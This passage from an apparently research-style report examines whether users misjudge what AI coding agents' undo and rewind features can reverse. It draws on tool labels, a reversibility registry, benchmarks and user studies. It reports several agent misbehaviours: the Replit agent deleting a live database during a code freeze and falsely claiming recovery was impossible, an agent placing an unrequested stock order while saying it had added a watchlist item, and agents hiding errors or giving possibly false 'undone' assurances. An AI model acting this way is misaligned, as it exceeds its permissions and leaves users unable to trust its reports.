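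Technical knowledge may not protect programmers who use coding agents from misunderstanding a feature they don't know well. Only 11.5% of the people in the 2018 survey had technical expertise, but 17 of Abu-Salma and Livshits' 25 participants did, by that study's criteria. Only three of the 25, who described themselves as security or privacy experts, correctly explained what private mode protects against.

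In the interviews, six participants tended to use private mode to visit malicious pages, and one said that doing so felt safer. However, the study did not compare them with people who understood the feature, so this is only a hint that misunderstanding it affects behavior.

Neither study tested an undo label. Researchers could test labels by describing the same feature to three groups, calling it "Rewind" for one, "Restore edited files" for another and a meaningless name such as "Feature K" for the third. They would ask each group whether the feature would bring back a deleted folder, 200 database rows and 40 sent emails. If the "Feature K" group overestimated what the feature could reverse as much as the other groups did, the labels probably did not cause the error.

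### Tool hints in the Model Context Protocol

A more exact approach is to label each action instead of the undo feature. The Model Context Protocol, through which many agents get their tools, has four labels of this kind. According to Model Context Protocol (2026), a post by the protocol's maintainers, developers can set them for each tool, and software should assume the cautious answer if they don't:

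| Hint | What it tells the software | Assumed if missing |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | No |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may destroy something, not just add to it | Yes |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call is safe | No |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside people or systems | Yes |

Marking a tool as destructive or non-destructive does not indicate whether anyone can reverse its changes. A tool that moves a file to the trash could count as destructive, even though the user can get the file back. A developer could mark a tool that sends email as non-destructive because it only adds something, but nobody can unsend the message.

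The maintainers warn that a hint may be false. A tool marked as read-only could delete files, so software must not rely on hints from untrusted sources. As of March 2026, they also knew of no product that showed users the hints when asking them to approve an action. The hints mostly affect whether the user gets a prompt at all. A user could also mistake the lack of a prompt for a sign that an action is easy to undo.

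MCPProxy's *Deep Dive* (2026) reports a proposal to add a `reversibleHint` for tools whose effects can be undone. The hint would distinguish sending an email from moving a file to the trash. But a yes-or-no value could not show whether undoing an action means a refund or an exact restoration, or that the user has only 30 days to restore the file.

### Five classes of reversibility

Waghmare and Sufi propose five Reversibility Classes, each with a suggested rule for how freely an agent may act. They have also drafted a registry that assigns a class to 536 tools, from which the examples below come:

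| Class | What recovery requires | Suggested rule | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing has changed | Act freely | Viewing staged changes in Git |
| R1, restorable | A full record of the old state, authority to write it back, and no outsider having seen the change | Act, then notify the user | Making a Git commit |
| R2, compensable | A known further action with a limited cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget | Creating a database table |
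| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | Resetting Git's staging area |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing suffices | Never act without authorization | Running a query that changes data |

An action with several effects takes the class of its most serious effect. A tool missing from the registry counts as R4 unless a trusted hint supports a lower class. Someone running an agent can lower a private file edit to R1 by having the harness confirm before each edit that it has saved a copy. If the copy fails, the original class applies. Unlike "rewind," the label "restorable" therefore has conditions that anyone can check.

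Most of the tools in the registry (333) only read information. Of the 203 that change something, 115 are in R4 and only 31 are in R1. By these draft ratings, exact restoration is uncommon among tools that make changes.

To compare the registry with the protocol's hints, Waghmare and Sufi converted the hints into classes. They put read-only tools in R0 and tools that deal with the outside world in R4, then split the remaining tools into non-destructive (R1) and destructive (R3). The registry and the hints disagreed on 118 of 481 tools. The class based on the hints was more cautious for 85 of these and less cautious for 33. All 13 compensable tools had to differ, because they belong in R2 and no combination of hints produces that class.

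### When a user's belief counts as wrong

Researchers could use the registry to mark users' answers if it were clearly right. Sufi checked it by reviewing 150 tools and rating 148 of them. His ratings matched the registry's for 75 tools, put 67 in a higher class and put six in a lower one. The check was not independent, because Sufi is a coauthor of the scheme and, for 139 of the tools, he approved batches of ratings that an AI system had proposed.

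| Registry class | Tools rated | Reviewer chose the same class |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | 34 | 28 |
| R1, restorable | 31 | 1 |
| R2, compensable | 16 | 5 |
| R3, hard to recover | 33 | 11 |
| R4, irreversible | 34 | 30 |

The review's ratings matched the registry's for most tools at the two extremes and for few in between. The sample included every R1 and R2 tool, although these are rare in the registry. If the match rate for each class held across all 536 tools, about 74% would match, mainly because read-only tools are common and easy to rate.

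The result for R1 matters most here because words like "restore" suggest that the old state comes back exactly. The registry classifies the effects of 31 tools as restorable, and the reviewer agreed on one of them. According to Waghmare and Sufi, the differences include assumptions about whether an outsider might notice the change, who can carry out the recovery, and whether to allow for a failed recovery. Their tests support some of the reviewer's caution. For example, a soft reset does not fully undo a Git commit that completes a merge.

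A survey question about whether an agent's commit is "reversible" therefore has no agreed correct answer. A user who says yes may be thinking of the code, while a researcher who marks this wrong may be thinking of a colleague who has already seen the commit, and neither is factually mistaken. Researchers can mostly avoid this problem by naming the feature, the change and the result in the question. For example, "After you press Rewind in Claude Code, will a file that the agent deleted with `rm` be back in its folder?" has a definite answer if the researcher specifies that no edit tool had touched the file. Someone who answers yes has overestimated the feature, however the deletion is classified.

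Even a precise question has to specify the software. Waghmare and Sufi typed drafts into web forms, closed the tab and reopened it with the browser's own command. Chromium and Firefox restored the draft in a plain text box, but Safari did not. All three lost the draft in an editor with formatting. The registry classifies closing a tab as R3, while the reviewer classified it as R4. A person who says that reopening a tab recovers their text may be right about the browser and form they use every day.

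### Approval requests under the five classes

More exact labels might also let agents interrupt users less, by asking for approval only when an action is hard to reverse. Waghmare and Sufi tested this on recordings of 2,158 agent runs from two existing benchmarks, 1,209 of them ordinary tasks with no attack. Their gate required approval for anything in R2 or above and also tracked whether the agent might leak data it had read. They compared it with a simple rule that required approval for every action that changes something.

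On the ordinary tasks, the gate would have required 1,904 approvals and the simple rule 1,895. Of the 770 ordinary runs that had succeeded, 119 would have needed no approval under the gate, compared with 118 under the simple rule. The classes did not reduce the number of requests, probably because so few changes in these tasks counted as restorable. Automatically saving a copy before eligible file changes would have removed only one request.

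The gate would have required approval before the harmful action in all 29 attacks that the researchers could trace to a particular action, compared with 18 under the simple rule. All 11 extra cases depended on treating a web page visit as a possible leak, so they are not evidence that rating reversibility catches attacks.

Exact classes could still be useful for showing users, in an approval request, that an action is irreversible and why. The replay did not test this, because it only counted the requests the gate would have triggered, and no one read or answered them.

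## What agents say about whether their actions can be undone

After a mistake, a user who can't tell from a button's name what it will restore may ask the agent, since it made the change and can usually name the command it ran. But whether the change can be undone often depends on copies that the harness or a hosting company keeps, and the agent may have no record of them. In the best-known case, an agent told its user that recovery was impossible, and the user then recovered the data.

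### The Replit deletion of July 2025

Jason Lemkin, who founded the business-software community SaaStr, spent part of July 2025 testing Replit's agent by building an app around a database of business contacts. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, according to The Stack. On about the ninth day, it deleted the live data:

1. Lemkin had declared a code freeze and told the agent to make no more changes without explicit permission.
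2. The agent ran `npm run db:push`, a command that typically changes a database's structure to match the code. By the agent's own account, this erased records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies.
3. The agent told Lemkin that Replit's rollback did not support databases, that recovery was impossible in this case and that it had destroyed every version of the database.
4. Lemkin went ahead with the rollback. "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work," he wrote on 18 July, in a post reproduced in LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025).

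Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin recovered the data "manually". But according to IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*, Replit spokesperson Patrick Purvis said that checkpoints had reversed the deletion. Lemkin's own post supports Purvis's account.

Replit's documentation already contradicted the agent. The quick-start guide of the time, quoted by The Stack, said that a rollback discarded later edits as well as "any database changes and AI conversation context". It also said rollbacks affected the "entire development environment", so a careful reader might have wondered whether they covered live data. In Lemkin's project the rollback did restore the live data, apparently because the agent was developing the app directly on the production database.

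Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by announcing that development and production would get separate databases. Checkpoint rollbacks now don't change the production database, so the agent's claim that a rollback could not restore production data was false in July 2025 but would be true today. A model trained on the old documentation could make the opposite mistake and claim that a checkpoint will restore production data.

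Masad also said that the agent had lacked access to the right internal documentation, and that Replit would force it to search there. Purvis later said that the agent had "hallucinated" that restoring was impossible, and that it now searched the documentation to give more accurate answers. Neither gave figures on how well this works. Searching the documentation should help with a question like Lemkin's, which the documentation answered directly. It would help less where Replit's pages disagree, as they now do on whether a rollback restores the development database by default. The documentation also can't show whether a particular user has a usable backup, so the agent would have to check the user's account.

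### An error towards pessimism

Fast Company, quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, took the incident as a warning that users might overestimate what coding agents can do. Lemkin may well have trusted the agent too much, but it led him to underestimate what he could recover.

It is unclear how firmly he believed the agent's answer. The Stack thought he had accepted it, and he told Fortune that he would now challenge such a claim instead of relying on it. Both suggest he believed the agent at first. However, he had tried the rollback by the time he posted on 18 July, about a day after the deletion. Vanlightly writes in *Remediation* that he went against the agent's advice.

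A user who takes such advice can lose data that was recoverable. Someone who believes a database is gone might spend a week rebuilding it by hand while a seven-day restore window runs out. If the agent has deleted files from a laptop, the user might keep working and overwrite data that recovery software could have found.

These mistakes are also unlikely to come to light, because a user who is wrongly told that recovery is impossible may stop trying. A false claim that a folder has been restored is easier to catch, since the user can open the folder and check. Lemkin's case became public because he tried the rollback anyway, so the small number of similar reports is weak evidence that the error is rare.

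The tone of the conversation may have contributed to the agent's prediction of total loss. In *Do not yell at the language model*, Goedecke notes how harshly Lemkin had treated the agent, which he had told to write an apology to Replit's support team. Goedecke argues that forcing a model to admit its mistakes is a bad idea. When Lemkin asked, the agent also rated the damage it had done at 95 out of 100, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*. A model that has just written several paragraphs about a catastrophe may be more likely to go on to predict total loss, but this is speculation that one conversation can't test. The agent said it had "panicked", but that explanation is no better, since a model can be wrong about its own behavior.

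### Why an agent can be wrong in either direction

Suppose the web shop's owner asks an agent whether it can bring back the price list it deleted. To answer correctly, the agent needs several facts that its conversation may not contain:

| What the agent needs to know | Where it could find out | Possible mistake if it guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the harness copied the file first | The harness's checkpoint store | Says the file is lost, although an earlier edit led the harness to save it |
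| Whether the deletion used the trash | Its own command and the service's documentation | Sends the owner to a trash folder that does not contain the file |
| How long the host keeps old data | The owner's plan and settings | Promises seven days of history when the owner has shortened it to six hours |
| Who has permission to restore the item | The organization's settings | Says recovery is impossible when an administrator could do it |

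The first and last mistakes are too pessimistic and the other two are too optimistic. A harness can save copies without putting anything about them in the model's context, so the model's only information may come from training data about some version of the product. It can still write a fluent, specific answer. The Replit agent's claim that it had destroyed all versions of the database sounded like the result of a check, but a correct check would have shown that the claim was false.

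An agent that relies on its tools' labels could also err in either direction, because the Model Context Protocol's hints, judged against Waghmare and Sufi's draft ratings, were too cautious for some tools and not cautious enough for others.

*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) warns that when a system restores an earlier state, claims that remain in the agent's context may no longer be true. For example, if the agent writes "`prices-2025.csv` is gone" and the owner then restores the file from a backup, the message stays in the conversation and the agent may repeat it later. The paper proposes separating general lessons, which the agent keeps after a rollback, from claims about the abandoned state.

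Another remedy is to record how to reverse a change when making it. Avinash Rajeev of the consultancy PwC told IT Brew that companies should have ordinary scripts, not agents, carry out critical tasks such as updating a database. A script can write an "undo file" containing the original state or the exact operation that would restore it. An agent with access to this file could use it to answer whether a change can be undone instead of guessing, although the file would not show whether a customer had already bought something at the wrong price.

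### Whether agents falsely report a recovery

If an agent falsely said it had restored data, the user would overestimate what it had reversed. Clear public cases are hard to find. The nearest is probably a July 2025 incident with Gemini CLI, described in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178*. Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, reported that the agent tried to create a folder, failed, and carried on as if the folder existed. It then moved files there one after another, overwriting all but one of them. The agent was wrong about the state of the disk, but it does not seem to have misreported the recovery. After attempts to reverse the damage failed, it called the result an "unacceptable, irreversible failure".

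An agent can also hide the need for an undo by misreporting what it did. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) gives an example from a simulated trading service. A user asked an agent running Qwen3-32B to add a company's stock to a watchlist, but the agent had no watchlist function at that point. It placed an order to buy one share and told the user that the stock was on the watchlist. The agent could cancel the order but not remove it from the service's records, so exact restoration was already impossible. The user could still have had the order canceled, but only after finding out about it.

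### How often agents repair and disclose errors

The benchmark *SecondChance* tests what agents do after an error. Most earlier benchmarks inject a fault, such as a function that stops working, which usually produces a visible failure. Dokme and colleagues instead looked for errors that agents had made on their own while attempting tasks in three simulated settings: customer service for telecom and banking, sequences of scripted requests, and personal apps. Such errors are often silent; for example, if an agent turns on roaming for the wrong phone line, the tool reports success.

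The researchers selected 129 errors. For each one, they restored the conversation and the simulated world to the moment just after the mistake and had other agents continue from there. They did this at four levels of help. Ten open-weight models continued from all 129 errors and two OpenAI models from 75 of them, for a total of 5,760 continuations.

A run counted as a complete recovery only if the agent corrected the error, damaged nothing else and finished the original task. In customer service, it also had to follow company policy, tell the user about the error and make no false claims. GPT-6.1-sol did best:

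| Help given to the agent | GPT-6.1-sol: error corrected | GPT-6.1-sol: complete recovery | All 12 models: error corrected | All 12 models: complete recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 16% | 2% | 2% |
| Told that an earlier action was a mistake | 21% | 15% | 2% | 2% |
| Told which action | 27% | 16% | 2% | 2% |
| Given guidance on repairing it | 43% | 27% | 11% | 5% |

Pointing out the mistake made little difference to most models. A user who writes "that was wrong, please undo it" gives the agent about as much help as it had in the second or third row, so these results are discouraging for anyone planning to rely on the agent for repairs. However, some of the errors had no possible fix. On the 37 errors in the first two settings with a known fix, GPT-6.1-sol completed 54% of recoveries when it had guidance. The test also included no Claude or Gemini models, and the best current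 agents may do better.

Dokme and colleagues measured how often models told the user about 18 customer-service errors that had a known fix. Without repair guidance, GPT-6.1-sol disclosed the error in 74% of runs. No other model did so in more than 6%, even after learning that there was an error or where it was. With guidance that called for explaining the error to the user, six of the 12 models disclosed it in more than 60% of runs. A language model judged whether each message counted as disclosure, and nobody checked those particular judgments by hand.

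With guidance, the small model gpt-oss-20b acknowledged the error in 61% of runs but corrected it in none. A message that the action "has been undone" counts as an acknowledgment whether or not it is true, so some of these acknowledgments could be false assurances. The published figures do not separate them from honest admissions.

Dokme and colleagues give no rate for false claims either. A run with a false claim did not count as a recovery, but in most cases the reviewers looked for false claims only after an automatic check had confirmed that the error was corrected. Runs that left the error in place had already failed, so they were not reviewed. An agent that says "I've fixed it" when it has not would be in that group, so the benchmark can't show how common such claims are.

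A truthful report can mislead too. In the personal-app tasks, 40 of the 84 runs that finished the original task left the error in place, including some with a duplicate payment. An agent could accurately tell the user that the task was done and leave out the second payment. When agents with guidance corrected an error in the scripted tasks, they later undid the correction in 13 of 84 runs. If an agent had announced the repair at the time, its statement would have become false for at least part of the run.

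### When the right answer is "I don't know"

Before testing any agent, Dokme and colleagues tried to establish whether each of the 129 errors had a fix. They counted a fix as demonstrated only if they had carried it out, and as impossible only if the simulation's code ruled it out:

| Could the error be fixed? | Number of errors | Errors that any agent corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, demonstrated | 57 | 45 |
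| No, proven impossible | 15 | 0 |
| Unknown | 57 | 4 |

The researchers had the full code of each simulation and still could not settle the question for 57 errors. An agent working through a company's tools usually has less information, so users should often be suspicious of a confident yes or no. The four corrected errors in the last row also show why "I found no way to undo this" differs from "this cannot be undone". The Replit agent had grounds for, at most, the first statement.

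In 30 of the scripted tasks, the researchers also tracked whether an error could still be fixed as the agent kept working. Nine errors could not be exactly repaired once the agent had made them. Fourteen could still be repaired at the end of the task, and the other seven were unclear. An agent would need to know which group its mistake was in to say how urgent the repair was.

*SecondChance* did not ask agents whether their mistakes were reversible, but its labels could be used to check their answers. A researcher could stop an agent just after each of the 72 errors with a definite label, ask "Can this be undone?", and count how often it wrongly says yes and how often it wrongly says no. The researcher could also test a fix like Replit's by comparing agents with and without access to the documentation.

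### Agents that have an undo tool

Agents can also act differently when their tools indicate that an action is reversible. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with requests that might fit more than one record. For example, a user asks an agent to cancel Sophia Silva's flight. The agent's search returns one reservation but reports two matches, so the agent can't know which one the user means without asking.

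In the main experiment, the cancellation tool's description said the action was permanent. For the undo test, the researchers changed the description to say the agent could undo the action at any time, and they added a tool for doing so. They ran both versions with 13 models on 16 requests, each naming a record that could match more than one entry.

Models that had held back when the action was permanent acted more often when they could undo it. The size of the increase depended on the model and the situation:

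- In one variation, the user first asked the agent to cancel another, unambiguous reservation, and the search then listed both of Sophia Silva's. Four models canceled more often by 21 to 44 percentage points.
- In another, the search returned only the first match, and its description said so. Three models canceled more often by 29 to 38 points.

Acting first can be reasonable when undoing is easy. By the standard Zhao and colleagues propose, an agent may cancel the reservation it sees if it tells the user about the other one while the cancellation can still be reversed. But of the 12 models that acted when the search reported a second match, 11 mentioned it in at most half of the runs in which they acted. A user who wasn't told would have no reason to use a working undo tool until Sophia Silva arrived at the airport.

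Telling the user afterward is much less useful when the action is permanent. In the main experiment, Qwen3.5-27B mentioned the other reservation in 63% of the runs in which it had canceled one, but by then neither the user nor the agent could reverse the cancellation.

The researchers counted a final message as disclosure if it contained both reservation numbers or words such as "another" and "both". This method could miss disclosures with unusual wording or count vague messages. The undo tool's description was accurate, but if a developer wrongly described an action as reversible, an agent might take the same extra risks without being able to undo the action.

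The undo test used 13 older models. Three newer ones, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 astra, took part in the main experiment but not in this test. In the main experiment, when the search showed a second reservation and the cancellation was permanent, these three models looked up the second reservation every time and never canceled either one without asking. Whether an undo tool would make them less careful has not been tested.

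## What studies show about users' beliefs

No published study appears to have asked users which changes a named undo feature in an AI agent reverses and checked their answers against what the feature does. Some studies have measured related beliefs, such as what an agent has already done or what a chatbot can do, and older experiments tested what people expected from undo in ordinary software. Labels, documentation and agents' own answers can all influence what users think an undo feature reverses, but they don't show what users think.

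### How to score beliefs about undo

Suppose a researcher describes ten changes from a run in Claude Code. For each one, users say whether going back to the first prompt with "Restore code and conversation" would reverse it. One respondent thinks that a rewind brings back any old file on the disk but leaves new files alone:

| Change | Does the rewind reverse it? | Respondent's answer |
|---|---|---|
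| Agent edits `shipping.json` with Edit | Yes | Yes |
| Agent creates `rates.js` with Write | Yes | No (underestimate) |
| Agent edits `old-rates.csv` with Edit, then deletes it with `rm` | Yes | Yes |
| Agent adds messages to the conversation | Yes | Yes |
| Agent deletes `prices-2025.csv` with `rm`, without ever editing it | No | Yes (overestimate) |
| Agent renames `logo.png` with `mv` | No | Yes (overestimate) |
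| Background subagent edits `footer.html` | No | Yes (overestimate) |
| Agent changes 200 rows in the live database | No | No |
| Agent emails 40 customers | No | No |
| Agent charges a card | No | No |

The overestimate rate is the share of changes beyond the feature's reach that the respondent thinks it can reverse. The underestimate rate is the share of reversible changes that they think it cannot:

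$$\text{overestimate rate} = \frac{3}{6} = 50\% \qquad \text{underestimate rate} = \frac{1}{4} = 25\%$$

This respondent got six of the ten right. Someone who answered "no" every time would also get six right, with an overestimate rate of 0% and an underestimate rate of 100%. Judged by overall score, the two would look equally well informed, but the first would be surprised to find files missing and the second would be surprised to see them restored.

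Both rates depend on which changes are in the list. If the researcher added four more emails to the list and the respondent correctly answered "no" to each, the overestimate rate would fall from 50% to 30% even though the respondent's beliefs had not changed. Separate results for each kind of change would therefore be more useful than a single rate.

The researcher could get the correct answers by doing the run and pressing rewind. This would be safer than using Waghmare and Sufi's draft registry, because its reviewer often disagreed with it.

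*Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026) used a similar method to study participants' beliefs about what their own programs would allow. Researchers compared participants' written statements with the code. One participant wrote that "unrelated users can see nothing", but the code let such users open a PDF. Another said they had thought of one point only while filling out the form. A survey about undo could prompt new beliefs in the same way, so it should let people answer that they had never thought about the question.

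### The TaskVM study

The closest study, in *Task-State Governance*, tested TaskVM, a prototype interface for supervising an agent that clicks and types in ordinary apps. For each item in a task, TaskVM shows the value the user wants, any value the agent must leave alone, and the value now on the screen. It also has the rollback preview mentioned earlier and marks each action as reversible, compensatable or irreversible.

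The researchers compared TaskVM with a chat interface, in which participants watched the agent's screen and sent it messages. All 37 participants completed three tasks with each interface. Most were university students or researchers, and many had little or no experience with this kind of agent. They watched recordings of real runs instead of a live agent. When a participant intervened, the recording continued along one of several scripted branches, so the agent's steps and errors were the same with both interfaces.

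During some tasks, participants rated their confidence from 0 to 100 and then answered three multiple-choice questions. The questions covered what the agent had already done, what its current goal was, and "governance facts", presumably things like which records the agent had to leave alone.

| Measure | Chat interface | TaskVM |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 70.8% | 70.4% |
| Responses with all three answers correct | 45.0% (9 of 20) | 57.1% (12 of 21) |
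| Individual questions correct | 73.3% (44 of 60) | 84.8% (56 of 66) |

Confidence exceeded the share of fully correct responses by about 26 points with the chat interface and 13 with TaskVM. This difference does not establish that TaskVM made people's beliefs more accurate, because the researchers could match responses across the two interfaces for only eight participants, of whom three did better with TaskVM, two did better with chat and three did equally well with both.

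It is also unclear whether participants were overconfident. Someone who is 90% sure of each answer should be only about 73% sure that all three are right, since $0.9^3 \approx 0.73$. If participants were rating how likely a typical answer was to be right, their confidence should be compared with their accuracy on individual questions. In that case, their confidence roughly matched their accuracy with the chat interface and was too low with TaskVM.

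Knowing what an agent has done matters for undo, because a user can't ask to reverse an email they don't know about. But someone could answer all three questions correctly and still think that a rollback would unsend the email. A good opportunity to ask about this was the task in which the agent messaged a contact that a meeting had moved and the experimenter then requested an undo, which the study's script treats as impossible. The researchers do not report what participants expected beforehand.

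Participants felt better able to recover with TaskVM than with the chat interface. On a seven-point scale, they rated the statement that they could correct unwanted actions 5.49 on average for TaskVM and 4.59 for chat. Eleven participants used rollback with TaskVM and two with chat. But their interventions succeeded equally often, in 12 of 35 scored cases with each interface. That comparison is doubtful because, by the end of the tasks, 36 of the 37 participants had succeeded with exactly one of the two interfaces. Chance would almost never produce this pattern, so how the researchers assigned or scored the tasks may have determined who succeeded.

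Fourteen participants later returned to try their own tasks with a live agent. One, who had used only the messaging app, asked for a checkpoint at every step "so I can roll back at any time". This participant may have overestimated rollback, which could not unsend the messages, or may only have wanted to return to an earlier point in the plan.

### Mistaken ideas about what AI tools can do

In *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025) looked for users' mistaken assumptions in 11,429 chats about Python programming from 2023 and 2024. The chatbot could only exchange text, so it could not open web pages, run code or remember earlier chats. Language models picked out likely cases, and the researchers reviewed 754 of them. In 450, the user's request assumed an ability that the chatbot lacked. In 221 chats, users expected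 it to read web pages, and in 84 they expected it to run code.

A few of these assumptions resemble beliefs about undo. In five chats, users tried to reset the conversation with a command such as "clear". The chatbot had no such command but never said so, and in one case it replied "Understood!" These users may have believed their earlier messages no longer affected its answers. Some users also asked for their "full code" with one change made, perhaps because they thought the chatbot stored snapshots as version control does. The researchers did not count these requests, since the users may simply have trusted the model to copy the rest correctly.

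The 450 chats cannot be used to estimate how common misconceptions are among users, because the 754 chats were chosen as likely cases and some users may have been testing the chatbot. For that reason, O'Brien and colleagues call them potential misconceptions. Many current assistants can browse the web and run code, so assuming that they can is often no longer a mistake.

The study's findings on repeated mistakes may be more lasting. The researchers used internet addresses to tell users apart. Of the users who expected web access, 18% did so in more than one chat, but none of the 62 who asked for pictures or other non-text output repeated that mistake. The chatbot explicitly said it lacked an ability in 63% of the chats about non-text output but in only 25% of those about web pages, and it sometimes invented what a page said. Users can easily see that a picture is missing but may not notice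 that a summary is invented. Users who met a clear refusal may also have stopped using the chatbot, which would produce the same pattern. If undo works the same way, users would be slower to correct their beliefs about it when it leaves a wrong price in a database than when it leaves a file missing.

In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026) watched 31 people use two general-purpose agents, OpenAI's Operator and Manus, for tasks such as planning a holiday or making slides. None had used such agents before. Some misunderstood "Take Over", a control that lets the user operate the agent's browser, for example to sign in, and then hand it back. One participant complained, "you're throwing the job back at me".

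Fourteen participants encountered at least one agent error, and many struggled to recover. When Operator froze, many did not realize anything was wrong, and some blamed the website or their own computer's security settings. The study is good evidence that new users can misread a control's name and misjudge what an agent is doing, but it did not test what participants thought they could undo.

### Experiments on undo in ordinary software

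In 1992, Wright, Monk and Harrison of the University of York tested whether people could predict what undo would do in Microsoft Word. *Alas I am Undone* (Dix, Mancini and Levialdi, 1996) reports that users of Word 5.1 could not always predict this. That version could undo only one step, but it treated a short burst of typing, or most uses of a dialog box, as a single step, and users found this grouping hard to predict. *Reflections on Undo* (Mancini, Dix and Levialdi) adds that the people tested were experienced Word users. Neither paper gives numbers, so it is unclear how common the errors were. Grouping is a larger problem with coding agents, where one step can cover every edit made in response to a prompt.

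Mancini and colleagues distinguish undo as an intention from undo as a function. The user intends to return to a past situation, while the function performs a specific action that may or may not achieve this. For example, a shop owner who presses rewind wants to get rid of the wrong prices, but the rewind only restores certain files.

The most natural definition of undo is that pressing it after any command, including another undo, leaves the system as if neither had happened. This definition cannot hold without exceptions. Suppose that command $a$ takes a system from state $s_0$ to $s_a$, while command $b$ would take it to $s_b$. Undo returns the system to $s_0$ in both cases. A second undo has to cancel the first, so it must lead to $s_a$ in one case and $s_b$ in the other. But the system is in the same state, $s_0$, both times, so $s_a$ and $s_b$ must be the same, which would mean that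 every command has the same effect.

Real programs avoid this by storing a history as well as the document and by using special rules for undoing an undo. These rules differ between programs, so users have to learn them for each one.

Cass, Fernandes and Polidore, in *An Empirical Evaluation of Undo Mechanisms* (2006), tested which kind of undo best matches people's expectations, which they say no earlier study had done. Suppose someone draws a box, types a label in it, and then draws a circle elsewhere. They now want to undo the box:

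- **Linear undo** works backwards from the latest action, so it removes the circle and the label before the box.
- **Script selective undo** takes out the box alone, without considering what depends on it.
- **Cascading selective undo**, which Cass and Fernandes proposed in *Modeling Dependencies for Cascading Selective Undo*, removes the box and the label that depends on it but keeps the circle.

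In an experiment that covered only one application, participants given no guidance tended towards undo that takes account of dependencies between actions. If people think about agents in the same way, someone who undoes a price change might expect the emails announcing it to be undone too, because they depended on the change. Most people know that undoing the change won't unsend the emails, but they may not think of this when they press the button.

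### What complaints reveal about belief

Most of the public evidence about undo in agents comes from complaints by people who lost something, and these people are not typical. Suppose 1,000 users lose a file to a shell command, and 100 of them expected the agent's rewind feature to restore it while 900 knew it would not. If 30 of the first group and 10 of the second complain online, 75% of the complaints come from people who overestimated rewind, although only 10% of the users did. Complaints also leave out people who hold the same mistaken belief but have not yet lost a file.

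A complaint may not reveal what the user believed. Someone who presses rewind after a deletion may expect it to work, or may just be trying everything. The best evidence is an expectation the user stated before the recovery failed. One Replit user, for example, had said they were counting on seven days of database history.

Feature requests can be evidence that a user understands the limits of checkpoints. A user who asks a company to make checkpoints cover ignored folders evidently knows by then that they do not. Hapuarachchi did not count feature requests as real use of a recovery mechanism, which makes sense for a study of outcomes. A study of beliefs should include them, because they are among the few public signs of this understanding.

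### Knowing the limits but not the agent's route

Many users may know what a rewind can't do and be mistaken only about how the agent made a particular change. This seems likely for emails and payments. *UNDO*, a set of undated UC Irvine course notes on interface design, states that users easily understand that nobody can undo a sent email, but have more difficulty with actions that affect only their own computer, such as overwriting a document. The notes cite no study for this.

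*Assistant or Actor?* (2026) found that students using a general-purpose agent trusted it less and wanted more confirmation in a task with an irreversible effect that other people could see. They did not react this way to a task the researchers had framed as having higher stakes. The tasks differed in several ways, so the students may have been reacting to the effect's visibility rather than its irreversibility, but they do seem to have noticed that this action was different.

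The research on private browsing found that people were least accurate about records on other people's computers. This does not necessarily conflict with the course notes, because sending an email is a familiar act with an obvious recipient, while a website logs visits without the visitor seeing it. An agent's change to a remote database may be more like the logged visit, especially if the user asked only for a price correction and did not know where the prices were stored.

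A user can know which kinds of file changes an undo feature covers and still misjudge whether it can restore a particular file. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes OpenDev, a coding agent with a one-command undo. The paper first says that OpenDev tracks "every file operation", and later explains that this log covers only changes made through the agent's own tools. A user who has read both statements still needs to know which tool deleted their file. Some participants observed by Shome and colleagues would not have known. One was surprised that Manus had made slides in HTML, the language of web pages.

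Someone could therefore score perfectly on the ten-change survey, which specifies how the agent made most of the changes, and still expect the wrong files back after a real run. To distinguish users who don't know a limit of rewind from those who don't notice that it applies, a researcher could show 100 users an ordinary Claude Code session in which the agent deletes a price list with `rm`, and ask whether a rewind would restore it. Suppose 40 wrongly say yes. The researcher would then ask those 40 whether a rewind restores files that the agent deletes with shell commands. If 30 correctly say no, they knew the limit but had not realized that it applied here. A general warning beside the rewind button would help only the other 10. The 30 would need the harness to show a message that it had no copy of this file.

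## Whether overestimating undo leads to riskier delegation

A user who wrongly expects rewind to restore deleted files loses nothing until an agent deletes one. The belief does more harm if it also leads the user to check the agent less, because more bad deletions will then go ahead. For that to happen, four things have to be true:

1. The user knows that the agent has an undo feature.
2. The user overestimates what it can reverse.
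3. The user therefore expects a mistake to cost less than it really would.
4. Because of that expectation, the user gives the agent more autonomy or checks its work less.

Vendors want undo to increase delegation. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Enabling Claude Code to work more autonomously* introduced checkpoints as a way to "pursue more ambitious and wide-scale tasks". The post also mentioned the main limits of checkpoints, but it doesn't show whether users went on to delegate such tasks. No published study seems to have followed users from a mistaken belief about undo to a decision about an agent, so the evidence for each step has to come from different sources.

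### When relying on undo is a mistake

A simple model can separate sensible reliance on undo from a mistake. Suppose a user can either check an agent's work, which catches every error, or let it run unchecked. Letting it run is worthwhile if

$$G > p \times L \times (1 - r)$$

Here $G$ is the value of the effort saved, $p$ is the chance of a serious error, $L$ is the loss from that error if nobody could reverse any of it, and $r$ is the share of that loss the user can recover. Users rarely know $r$, so they have to rely on what they believe it to be.

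Suppose checking a price update would take \$20 worth of the web shop owner's time. The update has a 2% chance of an error that does \$10,000 of damage: \$3,000 to files, \$6,500 to the live database and \$500 through mistaken emails. Rewind restores only the files, so $r$ is 30%. The owner thinks it restores the database too, which would make $r$ 95%.

| | What the owner believes | What is true |
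|---|---|---|
| Share recoverable | 95% | 30% |
| Expected loss after recovery | \$10 | \$140 |
| Effort saved by not checking | \$20 | \$20 |
| Net result of not checking | Gain of \$10 | Loss of \$120 |

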